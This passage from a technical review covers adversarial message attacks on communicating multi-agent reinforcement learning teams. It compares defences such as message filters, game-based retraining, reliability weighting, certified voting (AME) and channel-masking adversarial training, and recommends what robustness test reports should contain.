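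According to Standen and colleagues, their attacks had the greatest impact in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate. Where they did, they beat the baselines by an average of 42%. Different baselines had the greatest impact in the other half, so a tester cannot rely on one attack for every team.

### Observation sharing at the large junction

The largest losses occurred at the junction with up to 20 cars, where each car sent its uncompressed observations (observation sharing). Without an attack, the average reward was −28.2, with 0.14 collisions per episode and the usual 10-point penalty for each collision.

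| Attack | Reward, 25% of steps attacked | Reward, 50% | Reward, 75% | Collisions at 50% | Targeted actions changed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient selection, maximum loss | −152.2 | −218.4 | −177.6 | 18.03 | 99% |
| Gradient selection, weighted loss | −169.8 | −210.6 | −190.4 | 17.29 | 99% |
| Gap between best and worst estimate | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 | 15.23 | 96% |
| Highest estimate | −68.8 | −58.0 | −43.6 | 2.83 | 100% |
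| Ratio of highest to lowest estimate | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 | 0.16 | 100% |

With half the steps attacked, the maximum loss reduced the reward to −218.4 and raised collisions from almost none to 18 per episode. The attacker misled only one car at a time, but it could pick a different one at every step. A large team can therefore suffer badly here, even though Tu and colleagues found that more honest agents weaken an attack. In their test, more honest agents meant that a single receiver got more genuine messages alongside the false one. At the junction, more cars also mean more potential victims and more chances for collisions.

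The worst single result, −261.1 with 22.0 collisions, came from a baseline that attacks when the gap between the best and worst estimates is largest. The gradient attacks were less effective at higher attack rates, so a tester who tried only the highest rate would have underestimated them.

Selecting messages by gradient made no clear difference at this junction. With the maximum loss and half the steps attacked, randomly selected messages gave −227.7, slightly worse for the team than the −218.4 from those selected by gradient. Selecting by gradient was at least as good as random selection in 29 of the 30 combinations, though many of these were ties.

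The result depended heavily on the choice of loss. When the attacker used the untargeted loss in the same gradient method, the reward stayed near −31. A car can only go or stop, so every successful attack causes the same switch whichever loss is used, but the loss probably also affects which car is attacked and when. With two actions and a probability $p$ for the original one, the gradient of the untargeted loss is proportional to $1-p$, and that of the maximum loss to $p$. If $p = 0.99$, the factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The untargeted loss therefore directs the attack at cars that are almost undecided, for which a switch does little harm, while the maximum loss directs it at cars with a strong reason for their choice, such as a car braking to avoid another.

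The gap rule's results support this explanation. The rule also used the untargeted loss, but its attacks came at moments when the choice of action mattered, and it caused 15 to 22 collisions at the two higher attack rates.

### RIAL under the same attacks

Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on teams using RIAL, in which each message was one of four fixed pairs of numbers. At the large junction, the RIAL team's reward was −25.8 without an attack and −32.8 in its worst condition, which had 0.67 collisions per episode. The next table gives the lowest average reward for each communication method across all attacks and rates.

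| Task | Observation sharing, no attack | Observation sharing, worst | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Predator-prey with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.25 |
| Large junction | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

RIAL held up much better at both junctions and somewhat better in predator-prey. But in navigation, the RIAL team started from a lower reward and lost all of it.

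The limit on the attacker also favours RIAL. Each number in a RIAL message is either 1 or −1, so two valid messages are at least a distance of 2 apart. An attacker who can move a message by only 1 can get at most halfway from one valid message to another, and no RIAL agent would send the result. The experiment therefore does not show how RIAL would cope with a compromised agent that sends the wrong valid message. Standen and colleagues suggest moving each received message to the nearest valid one as a defence, but they did not test it.

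The experiment included only two communication methods, RIAL and observation sharing, and they differ in more than the size of their messages. It is therefore too early to conclude that a small vocabulary, or compression in general, makes a team safe.

### Changed actions and accidental improvements

The share of actions that an attack changes is a poor measure of damage, because a changed action may do no harm, as when a car on an empty road brakes for one step. The attack based on the ratio of highest to lowest estimate changed every action it targeted at both junctions, yet the reward stayed near −29 at the large junction and about −1.5 at the small one. At the small junction, the gap rule changed only 54% of the actions it targeted when it attacked three quarters of the steps, but it reduced the reward to −16.6.

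A tester should still record changed actions, because they help to explain a weak result. If an attack changes few actions, it may have failed for technical reasons, and a better-designed attack might work. If it changes many actions without doing damage, it probably comes at the wrong moments. Neither case fits the worst RIAL result at the large junction, where the attack reduced the reward to −32.8 but changed none of the victim's targeted actions (to two decimal places). It is unclear how that attack did any damage.

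Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation task with observation sharing, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. With RIAL, it rose from 0.68 to 1.38. An optimal team cannot benefit from having its actions changed, so these teams had not learned the task optimally. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption of well-trained agents with accurate estimates.

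The attacks depend on that assumption because they use the victim's estimates to decide which action is worst. If the estimates are wrong, the attack may push the agent towards a harmless or helpful action, making the team appear more robust than it is. If an attack improves the score, the tester should train the team further and repeat all the tests.

### What a test report should contain

Readers of a test report need to know how well the team performs without an attack. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for failures in teams that are not under attack. They run the team from many starting positions and count an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold. To judge a single team, they set the threshold two standard deviations below its average reward. To compare test methods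 across tasks, they use a low percentile of the normal rewards, so every team starts with the same failure rate. The percentile would also help a tester compare communication methods under attack, because teams like those in the navigation task earn different rewards even before an attack.

Averages over random starting positions can hide the few from which the team does badly. Gross and colleagues search for these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that gave the lowest rewards. Agents with a shared reward should expect similar results, so to save time, the search skips starting positions where their estimates of future reward roughly agree. In most of their tests, the search found more failures with this filter than without it. An attacker who can choose when to strike may wait for such a position, so starting some of the attacked episodes there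 is also worthwhile.

A credible report should contain at least the following.

- **The team without an attack:** the spread of its rewards, the number of training runs and episodes, and the score of a team trained without messages on the same task.
- **The limits on the attacker:** the complete threat model, with the permitted size of a change compared to the distance between ordinary messages. A limit of 1 means little to a reader who does not know that valid RIAL messages are 2 apart.
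- **A noise control:** the damage done by random changes of the same size, at the same steps and to the same agents.
- **The effort put into each attack:** the loss and number of gradient steps, or the number of training episodes and whether the adversary was still improving when training stopped.
- **The attack rate achieved:** the share of steps attacked in the actual episodes. Standen and colleagues set their thresholds on normal episodes, but the attacks changed the team's behaviour and with it the number of steps that passed the threshold.
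- **The damage:** collisions, missed targets or lost battles as well as reward, for every attack and rate, with the worst result clearly marked.
- **Attacks on the defended team:** results from an adversary that has trained against the defence. When Xue and colleagues retrained their adversary against a message filter that had restored the team's performance, the return fell again by about 30% in one task and 20% in the other.
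- **What the tester left out:** the communication methods, attackers and conditions that the tests did not cover.

The tester should repeat the worst condition with new episodes and report both averages, because the first may be low partly by chance. Testing eight attacks at three rates, as in the RIAL tests, gives 24 conditions. Even if no attack had any effect, the lowest of the 24 averages would typically be about two standard errors below the true average.

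A test without failures also has a margin of error. If an attack causes no collisions in 300 independent episodes, the collision rate under that attack could be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 collision-free episodes, and even then a stronger attack could cause more collisions.

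## Defending the agent that receives the messages

Authentication can't stop a compromised team member from signing a false message with its own valid key, so the receiving agent has to limit the damage. Researchers have tried repairing suspicious messages, reducing their influence, training agents against many attackers, and choosing each action by a vote across small groups of messages. These defences differ in how much the designer has to know in advance. A designer needs examples of the attack to build a filter, but only an upper limit on the number of false messages to use voting.

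### Repairing false messages

Xue and colleagues developed a learned attack that cut a CommNet team's return by up to 40%. They also built a filter that processes the messages before the team combines them.

1. One network, the anomaly detector, estimates the probability that each message is false. The filter then decides at random, with that probability, whether to repair the message.
2. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original.
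3. The repaired messages and the untouched ones go to the receivers in the usual way.

Both networks train against an attacker that no longer changes. The detector learns from the team's reward under attack and from labels that mark the false messages. The reconstructor minimises the squared difference between its output and the original message. It also trains on genuine messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. This training needs the labels and the original messages, which are normally available only in a simulator.

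The filter restored most of the lost performance. At the easy traffic junction, the attack had lowered TarMAC's success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. At the hard junction, the success rate rose from 88.75% to 93.2%, but the 95% interval around 93.2% is ±8.1 points, so the filter may have had no effect there. CommNet's return in predator-prey recovered towards its level without an attack. In two StarCraft tasks, teams using NDQ, a method that learns to send short messages, recovered to win rates of about 60% and 55%. The filter needed both of its networks. Recovery was poor when a random generator replaced the reconstructor, and also when the filter chose at random which agent's message to repair.

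The reconstructor's only input is the altered message. In these experiments, the compromised agent combined its genuine message with a learned change, so the reconstructor could learn to undo that change. If an attacker replaces the whole message, the reconstructor has nothing from which to recover the original. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, by Yu, Qiu and colleagues, raises the similar objection that a useful message contains something the receiver does not know, so the receiver cannot restore it once the attacker has overwritten it.

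### Retraining the filter as a game

As the attack tests showed, the filter became less effective once the attacker retrained against it. Retraining the filter against the new attacker would only invite another adaptation. Xue and colleagues therefore treat attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the team's loss, and train many versions of both. Their method, R-MACRL, repeats four steps:

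1. It tests every attacker against every filter and records the team's average return for each pair.
2. From this table, it calculates a Nash equilibrium, a random mixture of attackers and a random mixture of filters such that neither side can gain by changing its own mixture.
3. It trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the table, and stops when training produces nothing new.

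The result is a mixture of filters, which is harder to exploit than a single filter. The table shows the team's expected return, with 95% intervals, when it uses a filter trained against one attacker and when it uses the mixture.

| Method and task | Single filter | Mixture from the game |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, predator-prey | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet, predator-prey with a penalty for failed catches | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
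| TarMAC, easy junction | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
| TarMAC, hard junction | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, first StarCraft task | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ, second StarCraft task | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |

The mixture did better in every task, but only by 2.5 to 11%. With two attackers in a team of four, it raised the return from 15.50 to 15.86 in one StarCraft task, where the intervals overlap, and from 17.03 to 18.39 in another. The two attackers did not coordinate, so these results may overstate how well the defence works.

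A true equilibrium would guarantee the team a minimum return against any attacker. R-MACRL only approximates one, because reinforcement learning may fail to find the best attacker in step 3, and an attack it misses is never added to the table. A tester should therefore train several new attackers against the finished mixture, each starting from different random weights.

### Reducing the influence of doubtful messages

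A receiver can also keep a doubtful message but give it less weight. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok proposed this in 2020, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from related known ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. According to Sun, Zheng and colleagues, the model computes the probability that each partner is truthful. Xue and colleagues write that these probabilities serve as weights in an attention network. They object that the method works only for teams that use attention, and that it was designed for random attacks, so it is unclear how well it works against deliberate ones.

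Yu and colleagues let the receiver judge each message by what it has observed itself. Suppose a message reports a target at a certain spot, but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing. The receiver then has good reason to doubt the message. In their method, ADMAC, agent $i$ first calculates a preference for each action from its own history $h_i$. Each message $m_j$ then adds its own preferences, multiplied by a reliability weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

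$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, f_M(o_i, m_j)$$

Here $f_B$ and $f_M$ are learned networks and $o_i$ is the agent's current observation. A softmax turns the total preferences $v_i$ into probabilities.

For example, suppose a car's own history gives gas a preference of 1 and brake 0, and a warning adds 3 to brake. If the warning has a weight of 0.9, the car brakes 85% of the time, compared with 33% at a weight of 0.1. The low weight protects the car from false warnings but also makes it more likely to ignore a real danger.

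Training has three stages. The team first learns to act and communicate without attacks. Yu and colleagues then replace a third of the messages with random ones and another third with messages from a gradient attack. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without interference. Finally, a classifier learns to predict these labels from the message and the agent's history and observation. The labels measure whether a message is useful rather than genuine, so an altered message can count as reliable and a genuine one as unreliable.

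The tests used five agents in three tasks: collecting food, predator-prey, and a treasure hunt in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but depends on the others to collect it. Each message was false with a probability of up to 0.3. The attacks were Gaussian noise, the worst of ten random messages, and one-step and five-step gradient attacks. All four differ from the attacks in the training data. Yu and colleagues trained five models per method and ran 500 episodes for each setting. ADMAC had the best overall performance, measured by the number of steps the team needed to finish.

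The classifier was least accurate in the treasure hunt:

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Food collection | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator-prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure hunt | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Recall is the share of relevant messages that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Yu and colleagues also simulated a perfect classifier, and ADMAC came closest to the perfect classifier's results where its own classifier was most accurate. They acknowledge that a message with unique information is hard to judge, yet a team most needs a channel for such messages.

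ADMAC also has no guarantee. Yu and colleagues prove that lowering a message's weight reduces its influence on the action it favours most, but that influence can still be large because the formula does not limit the size of a message's preferences. A message with a weight of 0.1 that adds 30 to an action has the same effect as a fully trusted message that adds 3. None of the four attacks used an adversary that had learned over many episodes to get past the classifier, and the filter of Xue and colleagues failed that kind of test.

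### Training against many attackers

In adversarial training, agents practise under attack, so they need no separate filter. Sun and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the team, and found that the resulting agents were no more robust than undefended ones. They suggest that the team was too large, that agents could not know which senders would be false, and that the attacker could change messages too much. In tests by Yu and colleagues, however, adversarial training helped against strong attacks, though it slightly reduced performance when there was no attack. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues tested the team against an attacker that learned, while Yu and colleagues used noise and gradient attacks.

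A team that trains against one attacker can learn to resist only that attacker. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the team against a population of attackers. The attackers cooperate to disrupt the team, and each channel can receive a different false message. An evolutionary method generates new attackers, and the team trains in turn against the changing population.

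Training against a population of attackers covers coordinated attacks, which Xue and colleagues excluded, and doesn't require a fixed limit on the number of false messages. However, the team can only be expected to withstand attacks similar to those in the population. The designer can check this by keeping some attackers out of training and using them only for the final test.

### Ablated Message Ensemble: deciding by vote

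In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within stated limits can move the decision outside a stated set. AME assumes that at most $C$ of the $N-1$ messages an agent receives are false, where $C$ is less than half of $N-1$. The attacker can put anything in those messages, and AME doesn't try to identify them.

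During training, which includes no attacks, the agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step and learns to act on them. At run time, it applies the same policy to every possible subset of $k$ messages and gets one proposed action from each. If the actions are discrete, such as gas and brake, it takes the one proposed most often. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component.

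The certificate for continuous actions comes from counting subsets.

1. The agent can form $\binom{N-1}{k}$ subsets from its messages.
2. At least $N-1-C$ messages are genuine, so at least $\binom{N-1-C}{k}$ subsets contain no false message. Call these subsets clean.
3. If more than half of a list of numbers come from clean subsets, the median can't be below the lowest clean number or above the highest. With five numbers of which three are clean, for example, two false numbers cannot push the middle one outside the range of the three.

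The median therefore stays within the range of the clean proposals as long as

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Sun and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous actions under this condition. The condition always has a solution, because with $k=1$ it only requires that fewer than half the messages are false.

A clean majority is not enough for a vote between separate actions, because the clean subsets may disagree. The false messages can affect every subset that is not clean. To be sure that at least one clean subset supports the winning action, the agent has to check that the number of votes for it, $u_{\max}$, satisfies

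$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

For eight messages of which two are false, the two conditions give:

| $k$ | Subsets | Clean subsets | Clean majority (continuous actions) | Votes the winner needs (separate actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | yes | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | no | 37 |

Suppose that $k=2$ and that eight clean subsets vote for north and seven for east, while all 13 other subsets vote for south. South wins although no clean subset supports it. But its 13 votes are one fewer than the certificate requires, so the agent can see that the certificate does not apply at this step.

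With only two actions and a clean majority, the certificate for the action always applies, because the winner has at least half the votes and the attacker can affect fewer than half. With more actions, the clean subsets have to agree closely. For $k=2$, an action needs at least 14 of the 15 clean votes to be guaranteed to pass the check, compared with three of six for $k=1$.

### What the certificate covers

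For discrete actions, the certificate guarantees that the agent takes an action its policy could have chosen from some set of $k$ genuine messages. The attacker may still change the decision. With $k=2$ again, suppose 13 clean subsets vote for north and two for east. If the 13 other subsets vote for east, east wins 15 to 13. This result passes the check, although nearly all the clean subsets voted for north.

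For continuous actions, each component of the action lies between the lowest and highest values that the policy might have chosen from genuine messages. In an example from Sun and colleagues, clean subsets suggest speeds of 40 and 50 mph, so a speed of 45 is probably safe. But they acknowledge that the range can contain unsafe actions. If some clean subsets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the guaranteed range includes driving straight into it.

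The guarantee for the return is weaker still. If most subsets contain no attacked messages and the vote passes its check at every step, the agent's return under attack is no lower than the lowest return its policy could get from randomly chosen subsets without an attack. This lowest return includes episodes in which chance keeps hiding an important message from the agent. If such an episode can end in a collision, the guarantee does not rule out a collision under attack. Running the policy without an attack gives an estimate of the lowest return, but the worst episode may not occur in the test.

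For continuous actions, the guaranteed return depends on how much the permitted actions can differ in their effects:

$$V_{\text{attack}} \ge V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected return of the subset policy without an attack, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Two permitted actions can differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in immediate reward and by at most $\epsilon_P$ in next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, which can reach 2.

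This bound is often too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max} = 100$, $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, the permitted loss is already 99. If movement is deterministic, two slightly different accelerations lead to different next states, so $\epsilon_P$ is 2 however close those states are. The bound then gives no useful limit on the loss, although the guarantee about the action still holds.

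Both guarantees apply to one agent while the others follow fixed policies, and they assume that the agent's own observations are correct. They also assume that each message comes from a different sender, which a signing key shared by the whole team cannot ensure.

### Choosing the size of the subsets

A larger $k$ gives each decision more information but leaves a smaller share of clean subsets. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest $k$ that still gives a clean majority. Adding members to the team doesn't raise this limit much if the share of false messages, $q$, stays the same. In a very large team, the share of clean subsets is about $(1-q)^k$, which must exceed one half. The agent can use at most six messages per subset if 10% are false, three if 20% are false, and one if 30% are false.

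The number of subsets can also become too large to process. Eight messages with $k=2$ require 28 runs of the policy per decision, which is manageable. In a team of 30 with three false messages, the largest permitted $k$ is 5, which gives 118,755 subsets. Sun and colleagues allow the agent to use a random sample of them, but this makes the guarantee probabilistic. With 1,001 random subsets, the median in this team stays within the clean range with a probability of about 99.97% per step, or about 94% over an episode of 200 steps. With 101 subsets, the probability is only 86% per step.

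The agent could use larger subsets if it could first remove some false messages. Sun and colleagues suggest running the policy on one message at a time and measuring how far each resulting action is from the median action. Over 20 episodes with two false senders and six honest ones, the false senders had larger average distances. In the team of 30, removing one of the three false messages raises the largest permitted subset size $k$ from 5 to 8. But if the agent mistakenly removes a genuine message instead, only about 35% of the subsets of eight are free of false messages, and the certificate no longer holds.

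### AME under attack, and its cost without one

Sun and colleagues tested AME on a food-collection task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. In the food task, agents tell one another where they have seen food, and only the agent with the matching colour can eat it. In the inventory task, distributors restock three products and share the demand they observe. The designers defined the message formats in advance. AME used $k=2$, which defends against two false senders in both tasks.

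The strongest attacker used reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. Undefended agents and agents with adversarial training lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than an agent without messages. With one or two false senders, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which is more than the certificate covers, AME still did better than the other two methods. In a separate task, nine agents used learned messages to identify handwritten digits, and AME also performed well under attack there. The results are averages over five training runs.

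The learned attacker chose its messages from its own observations. An attacker that also knew the victim's situation might do more damage, but it could not break the guarantee about the action within the certificate's limits. In the food and inventory tasks, one agent's actions do not affect another's, so these tests do not show whether AME protects a team whose members can collide.

AME still resisted attacks better than the other methods when the agent used only one random pair of messages and took no vote. Such a pair is clean only 15 times out of 28, so part of AME's protection in this test must come from relying on fewer senders at a time.

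When there is no attack, the defense lowers performance less if the messages overlap more. In the inventory task, all distributors observe samples of the same demand, so two reports contain much of the information in eight. In tests by Yu and colleagues, AME performed poorly without an attack. They attribute this to the vote, which prevents an agent from using information that only one sender has.

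The subset condition makes this drawback unavoidable. The defense can withstand even one false message only if $k$ is less than half of $N-1$, which means each sender's message is in fewer than half of the subsets. A single sender therefore cannot outvote the others, whether it is lying or giving an honest warning that no other agent can give.

The setting of Yu and colleagues was also hard for AME. Each agent received only four messages, so AME could guarantee protection against at most one false message, and only with $k=1$. When each message had a 30% probability of being false, two or more were false in about 35% of steps. The comparison shows that AME works poorly for small teams, but it does not contradict the certificate.

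### Evidence from 2026

More recently, in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested their method, Herm, against several methods strengthened with AME and against CroMAC, another certified defence. They report that Herm did better than the other methods under various kinds of noise, on tasks that included StarCraft battles.

Herm changes the message format. It assigns a long random vector to each object, attribute and value, then combines these vectors into one message that might mean "enemy 2 has low health". The receiver reverses the combination and looks for the closest known value. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so moderate noise rarely makes the wrong value the closest. The messages usually have fewer than 256 numbers, but 256 numbers at 32 bits each take 8,192 bits, four times as many as a 64-number message.

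A compromised agent can encode a false statement as correctly as a true one, so resistance to noise does not protect the team from it. But because the receiver can decode the message, it could compare the statement with what its own sensors detect, which is impossible with an ordinary learned vector.

The attack study by Standen and colleagues, also from 2026, did not include any of these defences. Its attacker misleads one victim at a time, as in AME's threat model, so a suitable next test of AME would be to let that attacker replace $C$ messages completely.

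### Matching the defence to the threat

| Threat | Suitable defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider changes messages in transit | Authentication, with training on lost messages | Rejected messages are still missing |
| A jammer blocks messages | Training on bursts of lost messages | No defence restores the information |
| A compromised member uses a known attack and cannot adapt | The two-stage filter of Xue and colleagues | Fails when the attacker retrains |
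| A compromised member adapts to the defence | R-MACRL, or training against a population as in Yuan and colleagues | No guarantee against new attacks |
| Any number of messages may be false, but receivers can check some of the content | ADMAC | Poor at judging unique information |
| A known minority of senders is false, and the honest ones have overlapping information | AME | Ignores a warning from a single sender |

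None of the filters or votes helps the ten drones described earlier, because the jammer only removes or delays messages. AME could even make things worse if it counted missing messages as votes to continue as normal.

AME seems well suited to the eight cars with one compromised member, but a car can still ignore a hazard that only one honest car reports. Each car receives seven messages, of which at most one is false. It can therefore use subsets of three messages, and at least 20 of the 35 subsets contain no false message. The cars have only two actions, so the vote always passes its check. However, the message reporting the hazard is in only 15 subsets. If the other 20 favour gas, the receiver drives on, which is an acceptable action under the certificate.

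The designer could make the receiving car brake whenever any subset favours braking. It would then always act on an honest warning, but the compromised car could stop the traffic with a false one. This rule may be better where a collision is much worse than a delay. Giving the cars cameras that cover the junction would also help, because a receiver could check a warning against its own images.

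## How saving bandwidth changes the risk of attack

Voting protects a receiver only if it gets messages from enough honest senders, and a low-bandwidth link may not carry that many. Designers therefore have to plan bandwidth and security together. Some ways of saving bandwidth leave an attacker less to exploit, while others make the team depend more on the remaining messages.

### Two explanations for RIAL's resistance

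When Standen and colleagues attacked messages between cars at junctions, RIAL teams with four possible messages lost far less performance than teams that shared full observations. Having only four messages may have left the attacker few ways to mislead the receiver. Or the RIAL cars may have relied little on their messages, since each could also see the cells around it.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of vocabulary size, because its attacker could never turn one valid RIAL message into another. The attacker could also move each message only a straight-line distance of 1, which favoured RIAL because its messages have only two numbers. If every number matters equally to the receiver, the furthest an attacker can shift the receiver's preference within this limit grows with the square root of the message length, so it is 5.7 times as far with 64 numbers as with two.

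The cars may have relied little on messages, which would explain why most attacks on RIAL at the large junction changed almost none of the actions they targeted. But a change of 1 may also have been too small to matter. The experiment did not include a RIAL team with silenced messages or one trained without a channel, so it does not measure how much the cars relied on the messages they received.

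Standen and colleagues proposed correcting each received message by moving it to the nearest valid one. This also works for shared observations if they come from a fixed set. The attacker would then have to replace whole messages. With a vocabulary of $V$ messages and $C$ corrupted senders, it has $V^C$ combinations, or 16 for two RIAL senders with four possible messages each. But a single harmful message is enough. If one of the four messages means "the road is clear", a compromised car can send it while another car approaches.

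A small vocabulary still has two advantages. The receiver has probably seen every message in training, and a tester can try every false message instead of searching with gradients. However, a small vocabulary somewhat reduces performance. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared message formats on a simple lever-pulling task that requires communication. Continuous messages worked best, and discrete ones generally improved as the vocabulary grew, though even the smaller vocabularies were not much worse.

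To separate the two explanations, a tester could vary vocabulary and reliance independently. At the junction, this means training teams with four messages, 256 messages and continuous vectors, each once with cars that see neighbouring cells and once with cars that see nothing. The network, the timing of messages and the amount of training should stay the same. The test then has three steps:

1. Train a team without a channel for each level of vision, and measure how much the messages improve on it.
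2. At each attacked step, replace one message to one car with the most harmful message that a genuine sender could have sent. For the four-message team, the tester can try all three alternatives. For continuous vectors, a gradient search has to stay close to recorded messages.
3. Divide the success lost under attack by the success gained from the channel.

If the four-message team has a clearly lower ratio at both levels of vision, the small vocabulary itself protects the team. If the ratios are similar, RIAL probably resisted attack because its agents relied little on messages, and the designer should consider removing the channel.

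### When a few links carry most of the traffic

Sending less can also make a team depend more on a few links. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, studied T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to communicate with instead of broadcasting. They write that 30% of T2MAC's channels carry nearly 70% of its communication. Their frequency table implies a smaller imbalance in StarCraft. The busiest channel there has a value of 47.3 and the average is 28.6, so the busiest 30% can carry at most about half of the communication. Even so, an attacker who blocks the busiest 11 of the 36 channels between nine agents might remove half the messages, while blocking 11 channels at random would remove about 31%.

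A busy channel is not necessarily an important one. Ma and colleagues therefore train an adversary to find the critical channels, as part of a method called DMAC:

1. The adversary has one masking agent for each pair of team members, or 45 for ten cars. At every step, each masking agent decides whether to close the channel between its pair.
2. It bases the decision on both members' observations and on a summary of their neighbours, in which nearer neighbours count for more.
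3. A closed channel delivers nothing in either direction, and the team acts on what is left, with its policy unchanged.
4. The adversary earns more when the team earns less and when it closes fewer channels.

Its reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t\,(w_1 R_t + w_2 M_t) + \xi}$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $M_t$ is the number of closed channels, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Without $M_t$, the adversary could close every channel and never learn which ones matter. The formula as printed needs a positive total. Junction rewards are penalties, and if the total rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the adversary's reward would jump from about −10 to 10, so the designer would have to shift the team's rewards first.

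Each masking agent learns the value of closing its channel, and a second network combines these values using weights that cannot be negative. Making the best decision for each pair therefore gives the best joint decision. For ten cars, this replaces a search through 35 trillion combinations with 45 separate choices.

The communication policy then trains again while the adversary closes channels, so the policy has to find other routes for the same information. Ma and colleagues tested the retrained policy on a StarCraft battle with nine agents, navigation with seven, a junction with ten cars and predator-prey with eight. One attacker learned to minimise the team's reward, and another sent random messages within the valid range. The table shows how often the T2MAC team completed its task.

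| Attack and defence | StarCraft | Navigation | Junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, original team | 81.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| No attack, DMAC | 83.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned attack, original team | 27.8% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 37.9% |
| Learned attack, R-MACRL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Learned attack, AME | 37.6% | 42.4% | 50.8% | 40.5% |
| Learned attack, DMAC | 60.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 66.3% |
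| Random messages, original team | 32.1% | 37.7% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Random messages, DMAC | 69.9% | 70.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |

I2C followed the same pattern. Under the learned attack, its success rose from between 22.4% and 37.7% to between 58.3% and 67.3%.

The protection used little extra bandwidth. In StarCraft, the standard deviation between T2MAC's channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average traffic hardly changed (28.6 before and 28.4 after). In predator-prey, average traffic rose by 9%.

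The learned attack may have been weak, since random messages did slightly more damage to the original team at the junction. A better attacker might lower DMAC's results too. DMAC trains on missing messages, but the tests used false ones. The training evidently still helped, perhaps because the team came to rely less on any one channel, or less on messages overall. The comparison with AME and R-MACRL does not show which explanation is right, or whether it matters that the adversary picks critical channels. Retraining the same team with the same number of channels closed at random, and measuring its reliance on messages before and after, would help answer both questions.

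### Voting with fewer senders

AME gained little in these tests, possibly because T2MAC and I2C leave a receiver with few messages to vote on. For continuous actions, AME's guarantee requires more than half the subsets of messages to be clean. The table shows how that majority changes when a scheduler reduces the number of senders.

| Senders admitted | Corrupted senders among them | Clean single messages | Clean pairs |
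|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 28 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 of 7 | 10 of 21 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

With all eight senders, most pairs are clean. With four senders, one of them corrupted, exactly half the pairs are clean, which is not a majority, so the receiver has to use single messages instead. If the scheduler admits both corrupted agents, no subset size works. For separate actions such as gas and brake, the two corrupted agents could also always keep the winner below the number of votes that the certificate requires.

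A scheduler that picked four of the eight agents at random would admit both corrupted agents in 15 of 70 cases, or 21% of steps. The guarantee would therefore not hold on about nine steps of a 40-step episode. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several subset sizes and switching between them at run time. A receiver could then use pairs when it hears from every sender and single messages otherwise. Switching cannot help when half the admitted senders are corrupted. AME may still offer some protection without its guarantee, since it remained more robust than the undefended agents in their food-collection test even with subsets too large for the certificate.

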